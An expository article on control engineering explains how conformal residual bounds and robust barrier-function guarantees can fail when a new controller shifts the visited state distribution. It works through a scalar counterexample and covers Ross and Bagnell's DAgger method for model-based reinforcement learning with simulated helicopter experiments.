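# Closed-loop distribution shift and controller exploitation of learned-model error

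## What a residual bound says and what a verified controller inherits from it

Closed-loop distribution shift and model exploitation are two ways in which a controller can fail on a real machine after its designers have proved it safe on a model. Both arise from the common practice of fitting a model to recorded data, estimating from more data of the same kind how wrong the model can be, and then designing a controller that tolerates errors of that size. In closed-loop distribution shift, the new controller drives the machine into states, or applies inputs, that the data hardly covered, and the model's error there may be larger than the estimate. In model exploitation, an optimizer searches for the controller that performs best on the model and finds one that performs well there because the model is wrong. Both failures can occur even when the proof is correct, because the proof takes the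 error bound as given.

### Plant, model, residual

The plant is the real physical system under control. Its state x is a list of numbers describing its present condition, its input u is whatever the controller can set, and its true dynamics f give the rate at which the state changes: ẋ = f(x,u). In adaptive cruise control, for instance, the state holds a car's position, its speed and its gap to the car ahead, and the input is the force on the car.

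Engineers rarely know f exactly. They work with a learned model f̂, an approximation of f that they fit to data. It may be a weighted sum of simple functions, or a neural ODE, in which a neural network computes the rate of change and a numerical solver turns it into a trajectory, as in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026), where the model keeps learning while the system runs. The residual is what the model gets wrong at a given state and input:

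ε(x,u) = f(x,u) − f̂(x,u).

The residual is an error in a rate of change, so a small residual can add up to a large error in predicted position after a few seconds. The residual depends on the input as well as the state. For example, a model of a car may be accurate at 20 metres per second while the car coasts but inaccurate at the same speed under hard braking.

A policy π, also called a controller here, is the rule that turns states into inputs, u = π(x). Plant and policy together form a closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), in which the input changes the state and the state determines the input. If the initial state is drawn at random and π runs for T seconds, the states and inputs that occur have a probability distribution, called the visited distribution of π. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) considers a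 deterministic plant, where all the randomness comes from the initial state. Even then, changing the policy generally changes the visited distribution, although the plant and the initial states stay the same.

### Three claims under one name

A residual bound is a number r that the size of the residual is supposed not to exceed. At least three different claims go by that name:

- **Regional bound:** ‖ε(x,u)‖ ≤ r for every state and every input in some stated region.
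- **Trajectory bound:** ‖ε(x(t),u(t))‖ ≤ r at every time t from 0 to T along one particular trajectory.
- **Statistical bound:** when policy π runs from a randomly drawn initial state, the new trajectory satisfies the trajectory bound with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose a car model has residuals below 0.1 at ordinary speeds and around 2 at very high speed. Then r = 0.1 fails as a regional bound over all speeds, but it holds as a trajectory bound for every drive at ordinary speeds and as a statistical bound for a policy that stays at ordinary speeds on nine drives out of ten. It may not hold for a faster policy.

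A regional bound does not depend on the policy, so it covers any controller that keeps the plant inside the region. Classical robust control assumes such a bound. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) computes formal bounds for neural models and treats the error as a bounded disturbance. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) proves that a contraction certificate, which shows that nearby trajectories converge, carries over from the model to the plant if the residual and its partial derivatives are both small enough throughout the region. Preciado notes that a finite fitting error does not by itself provide these bounds.

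A trajectory bound is a much weaker requirement, but nobody can check it until the trajectory has happened. The statistical bound is a forecast of the trajectory bound, and is the version engineers can get from data alone.

### Split conformal prediction

The usual way to get a statistical bound is split conformal prediction, which ranks past errors and takes a high quantile as the bound. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) applies this method to residuals along whole trajectories. The procedure has four steps.

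1. Fit f̂ on a training set, and keep a separate calibration set that plays no part in the fit.
2. For the calibration set, draw n initial states independently and run one policy, the calibration policy, from each of them for T seconds.
3. Give each calibration trajectory a single score, the largest residual along it: s = sup ‖ε(x(t),u(t))‖ over t from 0 to T.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, add +∞ at the end, and take the k-th smallest, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. That value is r.

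With n = 200 calibration trajectories and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 201 = 180.9. Rounding up, r is the 181st smallest score, and 19 trajectories rank above it.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Running the same policy once more adds a new score to the 200 old ones. If the 201 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the new one is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 201. It lands at rank 181 or lower with probability at least 181/201, a little over 0.9, and in that case it does not exceed r. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is the weaker requirement, as *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) points out. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality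 of the model, so it still holds for a bad model, but r is large.

If n is smaller than (1 − α)/α, the rule picks the added infinity and the bound is empty, so α = 0.1 needs at least 9 calibration trajectories and α = 0.05 needs at least 19. The 90 per cent is an average over calibration sets. The true coverage (the fraction of new trajectories whose score stays within r) varies from one calibration set to another, and Hsu and Tsukamoto give its distribution as a beta distribution. For n = 200 and α = 0.1, its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.02, so an engineer with one calibration set should expect coverage of roughly 86 to 94 per cent.

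Each trajectory contains thousands of residuals, but it gets a single score because the residuals within a run depend on one another. *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction* (Chee, Silva and colleagues, 2024) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for time series. Lindemann and colleagues instead bound the prediction error at each time step separately and add up the failure probabilities. For a total failure probability of 0.1 over 50 steps, each step is allowed 0.002, which requires at least 499 calibration trajectories. Using one score per trajectory requires fewer, because the failure probability isn't divided among the steps.

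Sensors record at intervals, so the largest residual in step 3 may fall between two samples. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this by adding LΔt to the largest sampled value, where Δt is the sampling period and L is an upper bound on how fast the size of the residual can change along a trajectory.

### The robust barrier condition

A bound on the residual is useful only if the controller leaves room for it. One tool for this is the robust control barrier function. Choose a smooth function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe states, and call that set C. Then h is a robust control barrier function with margin r if, for every state x in a region that contains C, some permitted input u satisfies

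⟨∇h(x), f̂(x,u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The first term is the model's predicted rate of change of h. If the right-hand side were zero, the condition would let h fall no faster than γh, a limit that shrinks to zero at the edge of C. The right-hand side is the robustness margin, the most that a residual of size r could reduce the rate of change of h. The reduction is largest when the residual points directly opposite the gradient.

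The proof of safety takes a few lines. On the plant, the true rate of change of h includes the residual:

ḣ = ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + ⟨∇h, ε⟩ ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖ (r − ‖ε‖).

As long as ‖ε‖ ≤ r, the last term is not negative, so ḣ ≥ −γh. Hence e^(γt) h(x(t)) never decreases, and h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)). A plant that starts in C has h(x(0)) ≥ 0 and stays in C. (The full theorem also needs conditions that keep the solution from breaking down before time T.)

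This proof uses the residual only at the states and inputs that the plant passes through, so a trajectory bound is enough, and the model's error can be arbitrarily large everywhere else. A similar condition with a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from a target state and must keep decreasing, gives stability instead of safety.

Hsu and Tsukamoto use the conformal value r to set the margin in the barrier condition, an approach they call conformal robustness. In their cruise-control example, a car with a desired speed of 20 metres per second follows a leader driving at 15. A state is safe if the gap in metres is at least the speed in metres per second, which is a headway of one second. They fit the model by sparse regression on a short list of terms that omits v², although the plant's drag has a v² term, so some residual is unavoidable. Calibration at α = 0.05 over 5 seconds gave r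 = 0.102. The gradient of h has length √2 here, so the margin is about 0.144. At the edge of the safe set, the model must predict that h will grow by at least 0.144 metres per second. One metre inside the edge, with γ = 2, the model may predict a fall of up to 1.86 metres per second, where the ordinary condition would allow 2. At each moment, the controller applies the force that is closest to a simple speed controller's among those that meet the condition.

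Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the design in simulation on four plants, each time against the same design without the margin.

| Plant | Goal | α | T | r | Without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | stabilize | 0.10 | 5 s | 0.196 | misses the stability bound |
| Cruise control | keep a safe gap | 0.05 | 5 s | 0.102 | leaves the safe set |
| Constant-speed car with steering | avoid an obstacle | 0.10 | 10 s | 0.554 | hits the obstacle |
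| Cart with a pole | keep the pole upright | 0.05 | 5 s | 0.144 | misses the stability bound |

With the margin, all four controllers met their goals. Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that the margin matters, but it is weaker evidence for the stated probabilities. With no failures in the 30 cruise-control trajectories, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), nearly twice the stated limit of 5 per cent.

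### The argument in three premises

Written out, the case for safety is as follows.

1. When the calibration policy runs from a randomly drawn initial state, the residual stays at or below r for T seconds with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The deployed policy keeps the plant in the safe set along every trajectory on which the residual stays at or below r.
3. The bound in premise 1 also holds for trajectories of the deployed policy.

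Therefore, if the plant starts in the safe set, the deployed policy keeps it there for T seconds with probability at least 1 − α.

The conclusion holds only under the conditions on the bound. It covers only T seconds and initial states from the distribution used for the calibration runs, and its failure probability α applies to each run. α is an upper bound on the failure rate, which may be much lower, because a residual larger than r does harm only when it lowers h near the edge of the safe set.

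The same three premises appear in designs that have no barrier function. Chee and colleagues use conformal error intervals to tighten the constraints that a controller's planned trajectory must obey. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) replaces the barrier proof with reachability analysis, which computes all the states that the plant could reach. The method calibrates on 1,000 trajectories at α = 0.1, draws an error band around each predicted trajectory, and checks from 2,000 fresh initial states whether the band touches an unsafe state. The paper's theorem multiplies the fraction of safe cases, less a sampling correction, by 0.9 for the conformal bound and 0.95 for the sampling. Even if all 2,000 cases pass, the certified probability of safety is only about 0.83, partly because verification cannot remove the 0.9 factor that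 comes from the error bound.

Premises 1 and 2 are in little doubt, since the first is a fact about ranks and the second is calculus. Premise 3 is open to question. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume it, stating that the score of any newly sampled trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration scores. They add that the control need not be the same across the samples. For cases where no input quite meets the barrier condition, they collect a second calibration set under the finished controller, but they use it to measure how far the condition is violated and do not change r.

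How reasonable such an assumption is depends on what the scores measure. Lindemann and colleagues similarly assume that a self-driving car's actions do not change the distribution of nearby pedestrians' paths. That is roughly true if the car drives conservatively, and the pedestrians are at least separate from the car. A residual score has no such separation, because it is computed on the trajectory that the controller steers.

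Premise 3 needs no further argument in two cases. If r is a regional bound, it holds for every policy that stays in the region. If the deployed policy is the calibration policy, the calibration and deployment trajectories come from the same distribution. A controller built around a conformal margin normally fits neither case. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because the policy depends on r through the barrier condition and r depends on the policy through the trajectories that supply the scores. Fixing the policy beforehand would remove the circularity, but then r could not be used to design the controller, which was the reason for estimating it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give an example in which premise 3 fails and the plant becomes unsafe.

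## How feedback breaks exchangeability

The conformal bound carries over to a new controller only if the new trajectory's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. In a closed loop it usually isn't, because the engineer uses the calibration scores to choose the controller, and the controller then produces the new score. The result ranges from slightly reduced coverage to a bound that fails on every run.

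### The step that needs exchangeability

Random quantities Z₁, …, Z_m are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to m, the list (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same distribution as (Z₁, …, Z_m). Each quantity then has the same individual distribution, but they may depend on one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary digits that come out as 01 or 10 with probability 3/8 each, and as 00 or 11 with probability 1/8 each. Knowing one digit helps predict the other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

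The rank argument behind the conformal bound relies on exchangeability only to make every rank equally likely for the new score. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable because they come from applying the same function to n + 1 exchangeable data points.

On a deterministic plant, the score s(x(0), π) depends on the initial state x(0) and the policy π, so changing the controller changes the function that maps initial states to scores. The calibration scores are s(x(0), π_cal) and the new score is s(x(0), π_dep), where π_cal is the calibration policy and π_dep the deployed one. Even if the initial states are exchangeable, the scores need not be, because they come from two different functions.

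Exchangeability also breaks because the new score, besides having a different distribution, depends on the calibration scores: the margin r is computed from them, and π_dep depends on r. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study this dependence in protein engineering, where a laboratory fits a model to the proteins it has tested and uses the model to choose the next one. They call it feedback covariate shift, meaning that the new input depends on the earlier data while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this with standard covariate shift, where the new distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the observed data.

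For a controller with a conformal margin r, the change in the score distribution is a bigger problem than the dependence between new and old scores. With many calibration runs, r hardly varies from one calibration set to the next, so the resulting policy hardly varies either, provided it changes smoothly with r. The new scores are then nearly independent of the old ones, but they still follow a different distribution because a different policy generated them.

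### The circle

The circular dependence between margin and policy comes down to one inequality. Let π_r be the controller built with margin r, and let Q(r) be the 1 − α quantile of the scores on its trajectories, the smallest number that a new score under π_r stays within with probability at least 1 − α. The margin is adequate if

Q(r) ≤ r.

The left-hand side depends on the margin r. In cruise control, for example, a larger margin may make the car brake harder, which leads to larger errors if the model is inaccurate under hard braking. The engineer needs a margin that is still large enough after the controller has reacted to it.

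Conformal calibration under a different policy finds the quantile for π_cal, which may be above or below the quantile for π_r, so it doesn't solve this inequality. The bound may hold with room to spare if π_r is gentler than π_cal, but it may fail if π_r is more aggressive. The number of adequate margins depends on the plant and ranges from none to many.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, describe the same circular dependence in traffic as a logical deadlock. The car's plan depends on a bound on the error in predicting pedestrians, and changing the plan invalidates the bound. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, express this dependence as two maps. The first takes a distribution of trajectories to a margin, and the second takes that margin to the distribution that the resulting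 controller produces. The margin matches the data its own controller generates only if applying both maps returns the original distribution.

### Covariate shift, reactive agents and drift

How useful the old data are depends on what has changed. In the simplest case, the residual function ε(x,u) stays the same and only the visited states and inputs change. A car's drag at 40 metres per second, for example, does not depend on which controller brought it to that speed. Wang and colleagues state this condition formally as a change in the distribution of the model's inputs, with no change in the distribution of the error for any given input. This is covariate shift caused by the policy. The old data remain correct but may not cover the states and inputs that the new controller reaches.

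Exchangeability can fail when people and other agents respond to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) models a pedestrian whose next position depends on their current position, the car's position and input, and a random term for intentions. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car are therefore not exchangeable with records of people crossing in front of an accelerating one. The prediction error can change even when a pedestrian stands exactly where earlier ones stood.

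In Binny and Dixit's setting, the calibration runs use a controller that keeps no extra distance from other agents. Conformal prediction then supplies an extra distance, the controller becomes more cautious, and the other agents respond to the caution. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift. They take the related phrase "closed-loop distribution shift" from Mei and colleagues (2025), who studied robot navigation with a learned perception system. They also draw on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

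Which of these two cases applies depends partly on the model's inputs. Wang and colleagues feed the car's planned inputs into their pedestrian predictor, and assume that a pedestrian's next state depends only on the current states of the car and the pedestrian. Under that assumption, the pedestrian's reaction to the car follows a fixed relation, so the problem is covariate shift again. The assumption is reasonable for pedestrians who react to what the car is doing now, but it fails for those who have learned over several weeks that these cars always yield and so step out sooner. They now react differently than before to a car with the same position, speed and planned inputs, and no recording made under the old policy contains the new reaction.

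Drift is a change that would have happened under any controller. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists nightfall and worn sensors among the causes. Drift also breaks exchangeability. Barber, Candès and colleagues measured the effect on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999 in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022). They predicted the electricity passing between two states at 3,444 points in time. Their conformal intervals were meant to cover 90 per cent of the outcomes but covered 85.2 per cent. Shuffling the records into random order, which restores exchangeability, raised coverage to 89.9 per cent. The forecasts had no influence on the grid, so none of the lost coverage came from feedback.

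An engineer can tell drift from feedback by continuing to run the old controller. If errors grow under it too, the cause lies outside the controller. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for slow drift is to give recent data more weight, which brought coverage in the electricity experiment back to 89 per cent. That doesn't help when a new controller first takes over, because all the existing data come from the old one.

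One advantage of feedback over drift is that the engineer chooses the change. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on this, since an agent knows exactly how each candidate policy would distribute its actions, even though it does not know how the world will respond to a new policy. If outside conditions also shift, the method may need recalibration.

### A safety margin that makes the plant unsafe

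Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example with a single state, in which every quantity can be worked out by hand. The model is ẋ = u and the plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u. The residual is the difference,

ε(x,u) = −(1 + x)u − u = −(2 + x)u.

The safe states are x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x, and the initial state is uniform between 0 and 1. The model has the sign of the input's effect wrong, so a positive input raises x in the model but lowers it on the plant.

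The calibration policy applies u = −0.3 at all times, for T = 2 seconds. On the plant this gives ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), with the solution

x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1.

Since x only rises, every calibration run is safe. The size of the residual is 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the run, so the score is

s = 0.3(1 + (1 + x(0))e^0.6).

With e^0.6 ≈ 1.822, the scores are uniform between 0.85 and 1.39. For α = 0.1, the margin is their 90 per cent quantile:

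r = 0.3(1 + 1.9 × 1.822) ≈ 1.34.

Now the engineer builds the controller. The gradient of h is 1, so with γ = 0.5 the robust barrier condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The controller applies the permitted input closest to the old one, −0.3. For every x between 0 and 1, that is the smallest permitted input,

u = 1.34 − 0.5x.

The old input was −0.3 everywhere. The new one lies between 0.84 and 1.34 and has the opposite sign.

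On the plant, the residual now has size (2 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x). At time zero this is at least 2.5 for every initial state, so the bound of 1.34 fails on every run before the plant has moved. The state then follows

ẋ = −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x).

For x between 0 and 1, the product on the right is at least 1.34. The state therefore falls by at least 1.34 per second, so every run leaves the safe set within 0.75 seconds.

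The last column below shows the same design with the margin set to zero, so that the barrier condition is only u ≥ −0.5x.

| | Calibration policy | Margin 1.34 | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input for x from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | 1.34 − 0.5x | the larger of −0.3 and −0.5x |
| Scores over 2 seconds | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 | 0 to 1.39 |
| Runs that stay safe | all | none | all |

Without a margin, the input is never positive in the safe set, so x never falls and the plant stays safe. The margin causes the failure. At the edge of the safe set, a margin of r forces an input of at least r, and an input of r produces a residual of 2r. Doubling the margin would also double the error there.

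No constant margin gives 90 per cent coverage in this example, so the inequality Q(r) ≤ r has no solution. With a margin of 0.1 or more, the bound fails at time zero for the initial states nearest the edge, which make up more than a tenth of the total. With a margin below 0.1, it fails at time zero for every initial state above 0.4, where the controller applies an input of size at least 0.1 and the residual is at least 0.24.

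The example is extreme because the model's error on every calibration run was larger than the rate of change it was supposed to predict. An engineer who looked at the data would have rejected the model. But the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on the model being good, so the test is still fair, and it shows that the guarantee doesn't survive a change of controller. It doesn't show how often practical designs fail this way. In a pendulum simulation in the same paper, a bound calibrated only once held up well.

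### How much coverage a shift can cost

When the shift is partial, the loss of coverage is bounded. The bound depends on the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Take one calibration set and the r it produces. Let P be the distribution of scores under the calibration policy and P_r the distribution under the new controller. "The score is at most r" is a single event, so its probability under P_r is lower than under P by at most d(P, P_r), the total variation distance between them. Averaging over calibration sets gives

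coverage ≥ 1 − α − (average of d(P, P_r)).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an argument of this kind for a new distribution that doesn't depend on the calibration data. The version here allows such dependence because it compares the two policies separately for each calibration set.

Barber and colleagues prove a more general limit that assumes nothing about how the data points depend on one another. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new data point and the i-th calibration point trade places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

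coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d(R, R¹) + … + d(R, Rⁿ))/(n + 1).

If the scores are exchangeable, every distance in the sum is zero, so the usual guarantee holds. If the data points are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the old and new distributions.

With α = 0.1, the simpler limit guarantees coverage of at least 85 per cent when the average distance is 0.05, but guarantees nothing when the distance is 0.9 or more. In the scalar example, the largest calibration score is 1.39 and the smallest deployed score is 2.68, so the distance is 1 and the lower limit on coverage is −0.1, which any probability satisfies. A sharper theorem would not help here because, as Barber and colleagues point out, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new data bear no resemblance to the old.

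Because these distances compare scores rather than whole trajectories, the limit can be nearly exact when the controller changes only slightly. Suppose that in the scalar example the new controller applied −0.303 instead of −0.3, a change of one per cent. The scores would be uniform between 0.86 and 1.41 instead of between 0.85 and 1.39, and the distance between the two score distributions would be about 0.037. The limit would then guarantee coverage of 86.3 per cent, and the true figure would be 86.5 per cent. But no trajectory of inputs under one policy ever occurs under the other, so the distance between the trajectory distributions would be 1. For deterministic controllers like these, a limit based on whole trajectories would therefore be useless even for tiny changes.

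The limit is harder to use in practice, because the engineer has to know the total variation distance before running the new controller. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate this distance without the two densities. Test runs of the new controller would provide an estimate, but those runs could calibrate a new bound directly. If theory provides a value δ for the distance, the engineer can compensate by using a higher quantile of the old scores. For example, if the permitted failure probability α is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the engineer would use the 95 per cent quantile. Wang and colleagues use this correction, which requires δ to be smaller than α.

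Total variation also measures only the size of a shift, so it can't be used to determine whether coverage will rise or fall. Coverage would rise, for example, if the new controller applied smaller inputs to a plant whose residual grows with the input. Barber and colleagues note that predicting the direction in advance requires further assumptions about the data.

### Whether more calibration data would help

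Adding calibration runs to capture rare large errors improves the bound only for the old policy, so a larger calibration set would not have made the bound valid for the new one.

A stricter form of the guarantee, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, shows what the extra runs buy. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the true coverage under the calibration policy is at least 90 per cent. To allow for bad luck in the sample, the engineer must take a quantile above the 90 per cent one:

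| Calibration runs | Quantile of the scores used as r |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98.7 per cent |
| 2,000 | 92.7 per cent |
| 20,000 | 90.9 per cent |

As the number of runs grows, the allowance shrinks and r approaches the exact 90 per cent quantile for the old policy, so more data will usually make the margin smaller. If the new controller causes larger errors than the old one, the margin should be larger instead.

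In the scalar example, the bound fails on every deployed run. Sampling error does not cause these failures, because r is already the exact quantile, the value that an unlimited number of calibration runs would give.

A better objection is that the engineer needed more varied data rather than more of the same. Runs with other inputs would have shown that a positive input lowers x, and the engineer could then have corrected the model. But collecting those runs means changing the calibration policy and has little to do with sample size, since runs at u = −0.3 contain no measurement at u = 1.34, however many the engineer records.

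## Models that fit their data and fail where the new controller goes

A learned model can have a very small average error on its training data and still be useless to a controller built from it, because the new controller visits states and inputs in different proportions from those in the data.

Suppose a model is exact everywhere except in one region, where its error is 1. If the policy that gathered the data spent 0.1 per cent of its time in that region, the model's average error on the data is 0.001. If a new controller spends half its time there, the same model's average error rises to 0.5. The average is 500 times as large because the new controller spends 500 times as much of its time in the region.

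A model's average error under a new policy is at most c times its average error on the data. To find c, divide how often each state-input pair occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs in the data, and take the largest ratio. (For continuous states, the ratio is between probability densities.) If c is finite, reducing the average error on the data reduces this bound in proportion.

### What a low training error guarantees

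Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a theorem relating this ratio to control performance. "Agnostic" means the true plant need not be among the models the engineer considers.

The theorem is in discrete time and allows a random plant. F(x,u) is the probability distribution of the next state after input u in state x, and F̂(x,u) is the model's version of it. Each step has a cost, taken here to lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor β below 1 makes later costs count less. J(π) is the expected total discounted cost of policy π on the plant, and Ĵ(π) is the same quantity on the model.

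The batch method draws state-input pairs independently from an exploration distribution ν, records the next state for each, fits F̂ once, and computes a policy π_new that is optimal or nearly optimal on the model. Then, for any other policy π′,

J(π_new) ≤ J(π′) + g + ½ [c(π_new) + c(π′)] H e.

- The comparison policy π′ can be any policy, such as the best one for the plant. The difference J(π_new) − J(π′) is the regret.
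- The planning gap g is Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π′). It is zero or negative if π_new is optimal on the model.
- The training error e is the average distance between F and F̂ under ν. The distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- The mismatch ratio c(π) is the largest ratio between the visited distribution of π, with later steps counting less, and ν.
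- The factor H = β/(1 − β)² converts one-step errors into errors in total cost.

The proof splits the regret into three parts:

J(π_new) − J(π′) = [J(π_new) − Ĵ(π_new)] + [Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)].

The middle bracket is g. Each outer bracket is the model's error in predicting one policy's total cost. This error is at most H/2 times the average model error along that policy's trajectories on the plant. The data give the average error only under ν, but the average under the distribution the policy visits is at most c times as large.

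With β = 0.9, H is 90 and every total cost lies between 0 and 10. If the training error is 0.001, π_new is optimal on the model, and both ratios are 1, the regret is at most 0.09. Raising c(π_new) to 500, as in the example above, raises the limit to about 22.5, which is uninformative because no regret can exceed 10. Ross and Bagnell show that the theorem is tight, meaning that the regret equals the limit in some systems, so a better proof could not remove the ratio.

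The two ratios have different causes. A large c(π′) means that the data contain few of the states the good policy visits, and no method can be expected to match that policy from such data. A large c(π_new) comes from fitting the model before anyone knows which policy it will lead to.

### Why the ratio can be infinite

If the new policy reaches any state-input pair that has zero probability under ν, the ratio is infinite. This happens easily with deterministic controllers. In the scalar example of the previous section, the calibration policy always applied −0.3, so any other input, even −0.303, has an infinite ratio. Adding random noise to the inputs helps only if the noise spreads widely enough. The ratio of two bell curves with equal width but different centres grows without limit in the tail.

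*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) proves a related result for a fixed policy that starts from different states, such as those from which a robot must recover after a mistake. A bound on the density ratio limits how much the model error can grow. Without that bound, no finite factor limits the growth for all distributions.

A model can be correct in the new region even when the ratio is infinite. The data in the scalar example came from the plant ẋ = −(1 + x)u with u = −0.3. Fitting a model of the form ẋ = (a + bx)u to these data would recover the plant exactly and give correct predictions at every input. But the model ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), in which the input has no effect, fits the same data equally well. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the plant, which the ratio does not take into account.

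Ross and Bagnell expect large ratios to be common in practice. The model may badly underestimate the cost in regions that ν rarely samples, and a policy that minimizes cost on the model will then steer the system into those regions.

A uniform ν is often the best choice for the batch method because it covers every region. But in a finite system, the ratio can then be as large as the number of state-input pairs. The helicopter in Ross and Bagnell's experiments has 21 state variables and 4 inputs, and dividing each into only 10 levels gives 10²⁵ pairs. Uniform sampling also requires being able to put the plant into any state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real helicopter.

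Data from the old policy can remove only part of the error. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the model's error in predicting the old policy's performance from its error in predicting the new policy's. Their method replays recorded transitions and uses the model only to predict how the next state would change under a different input. With unlimited data, this removes the error under the old policy, however poor the model is. The error under the new policy still depends on how well the model generalizes, and they assume that it does generalize.

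### Collecting data where the new policy goes

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the new policy and add what happens to the training data. (The opposite approach is to penalize a policy for leaving the data.) They adapt DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and others had developed for training policies to imitate an expert. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute a policy π_n that is optimal or nearly optimal on the current model.
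2. Collect m transitions on the plant. For each one, toss a fair coin to decide whether to run π_n or to sample from the exploration distribution ν.
3. Add the transitions to all the earlier data.
4. Refit the model on the whole collection.

In the example at the start of this section, the new controller spends half its time in the region where the model is wrong. About a quarter of the next batch would then come from that region, compared with a thousandth of the original data.

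After N rounds, the engineer can keep the policy with the lowest cost, or pick one of the N policies at random for each run. Both satisfy

J ≤ J(π′) + ḡ + c(π′) H (e* + λ_N).

Here ḡ is the average planning gap over the rounds. The term e* is the lowest average error any single model in the class achieves on the pooled data, and λ_N is the amount by which the successive models' average error exceeds e*. The ratio c(π_new) no longer appears.

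It disappears because half of each batch comes from the current policy. The average error on a batch is the mean of the errors under π_n and ν, so a low batch error means a low error under π_n too. But the engineer computed π_n from a model fitted before that batch existed, so the proof also needs the models to predict new batches well. A fitting procedure with this property is called no-regret. Over many rounds, its average error comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and λ_N tends to zero, typically as 1/√N. For linear models, one such procedure is to refit on all the data with a small penalty on large parameters.

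The guarantee still has demanding requirements. Some model in the class must fit the pooled data well, including the data from early, bad policies. The exploration distribution must cover a good policy, or c(π′) will be large. Engineers can obtain such a distribution from expert demonstrations or from a trajectory they want the plant to follow. The optimizer must also solve the control problems well on average across rounds.

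The fitted error is harder to control than it appears from the formula, because the data contain only individual next states, not the distribution F. In practice, engineers maximize the likelihood of the data, which minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between F and F̂. The error in the theorem is at most the square root of twice that divergence, so guaranteeing an error of 0.001 this way requires a divergence of 0.0000005.

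DAgger also requires running every intermediate policy on the plant. Its theorem bounds the cost of the best policy and the average cost across all of them, but any single round may go badly. Repeatedly recalibrating a conformal margin likewise requires trials under each new controller. DAgger's guarantee concerns expected cost, so it does not provide a residual bound r for a barrier condition.

If a good exploration distribution and adequate planning still don't produce a good policy, the engineer can conclude that no model in the class fits the pooled data and that a richer class is needed. With the batch method, by contrast, the controller can fail even when training error is low.

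### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with two tasks. In the first, the helicopter had to hover, with or without a one-step control delay. In the second, the nose-in funnel, it had to fly four circles of radius 5 with its nose pointing at the centre. The models were linear, with time-varying coefficients for the funnel. They could not represent the delay, so the delayed hover task tests the agnostic case.

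The batch method and DAgger each used three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired trajectory, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its inputs. A third method, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2005, used the expert only in the first round. After that, it collected data only with its current policy and refit the model on all the data collected so far. All results are averages over 20 repetitions.

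| | Hover, no delay | Hover, delay | Nose-in funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per round | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Rounds | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Batch | good with one exploration distribution | good with one exploration distribution | worse than DAgger, not good with every exploration distribution |
| DAgger | good with all three | good with all three | good with all three |
| Abbeel and Ng | improves, then levels off | improves, then levels off | improves slightly |

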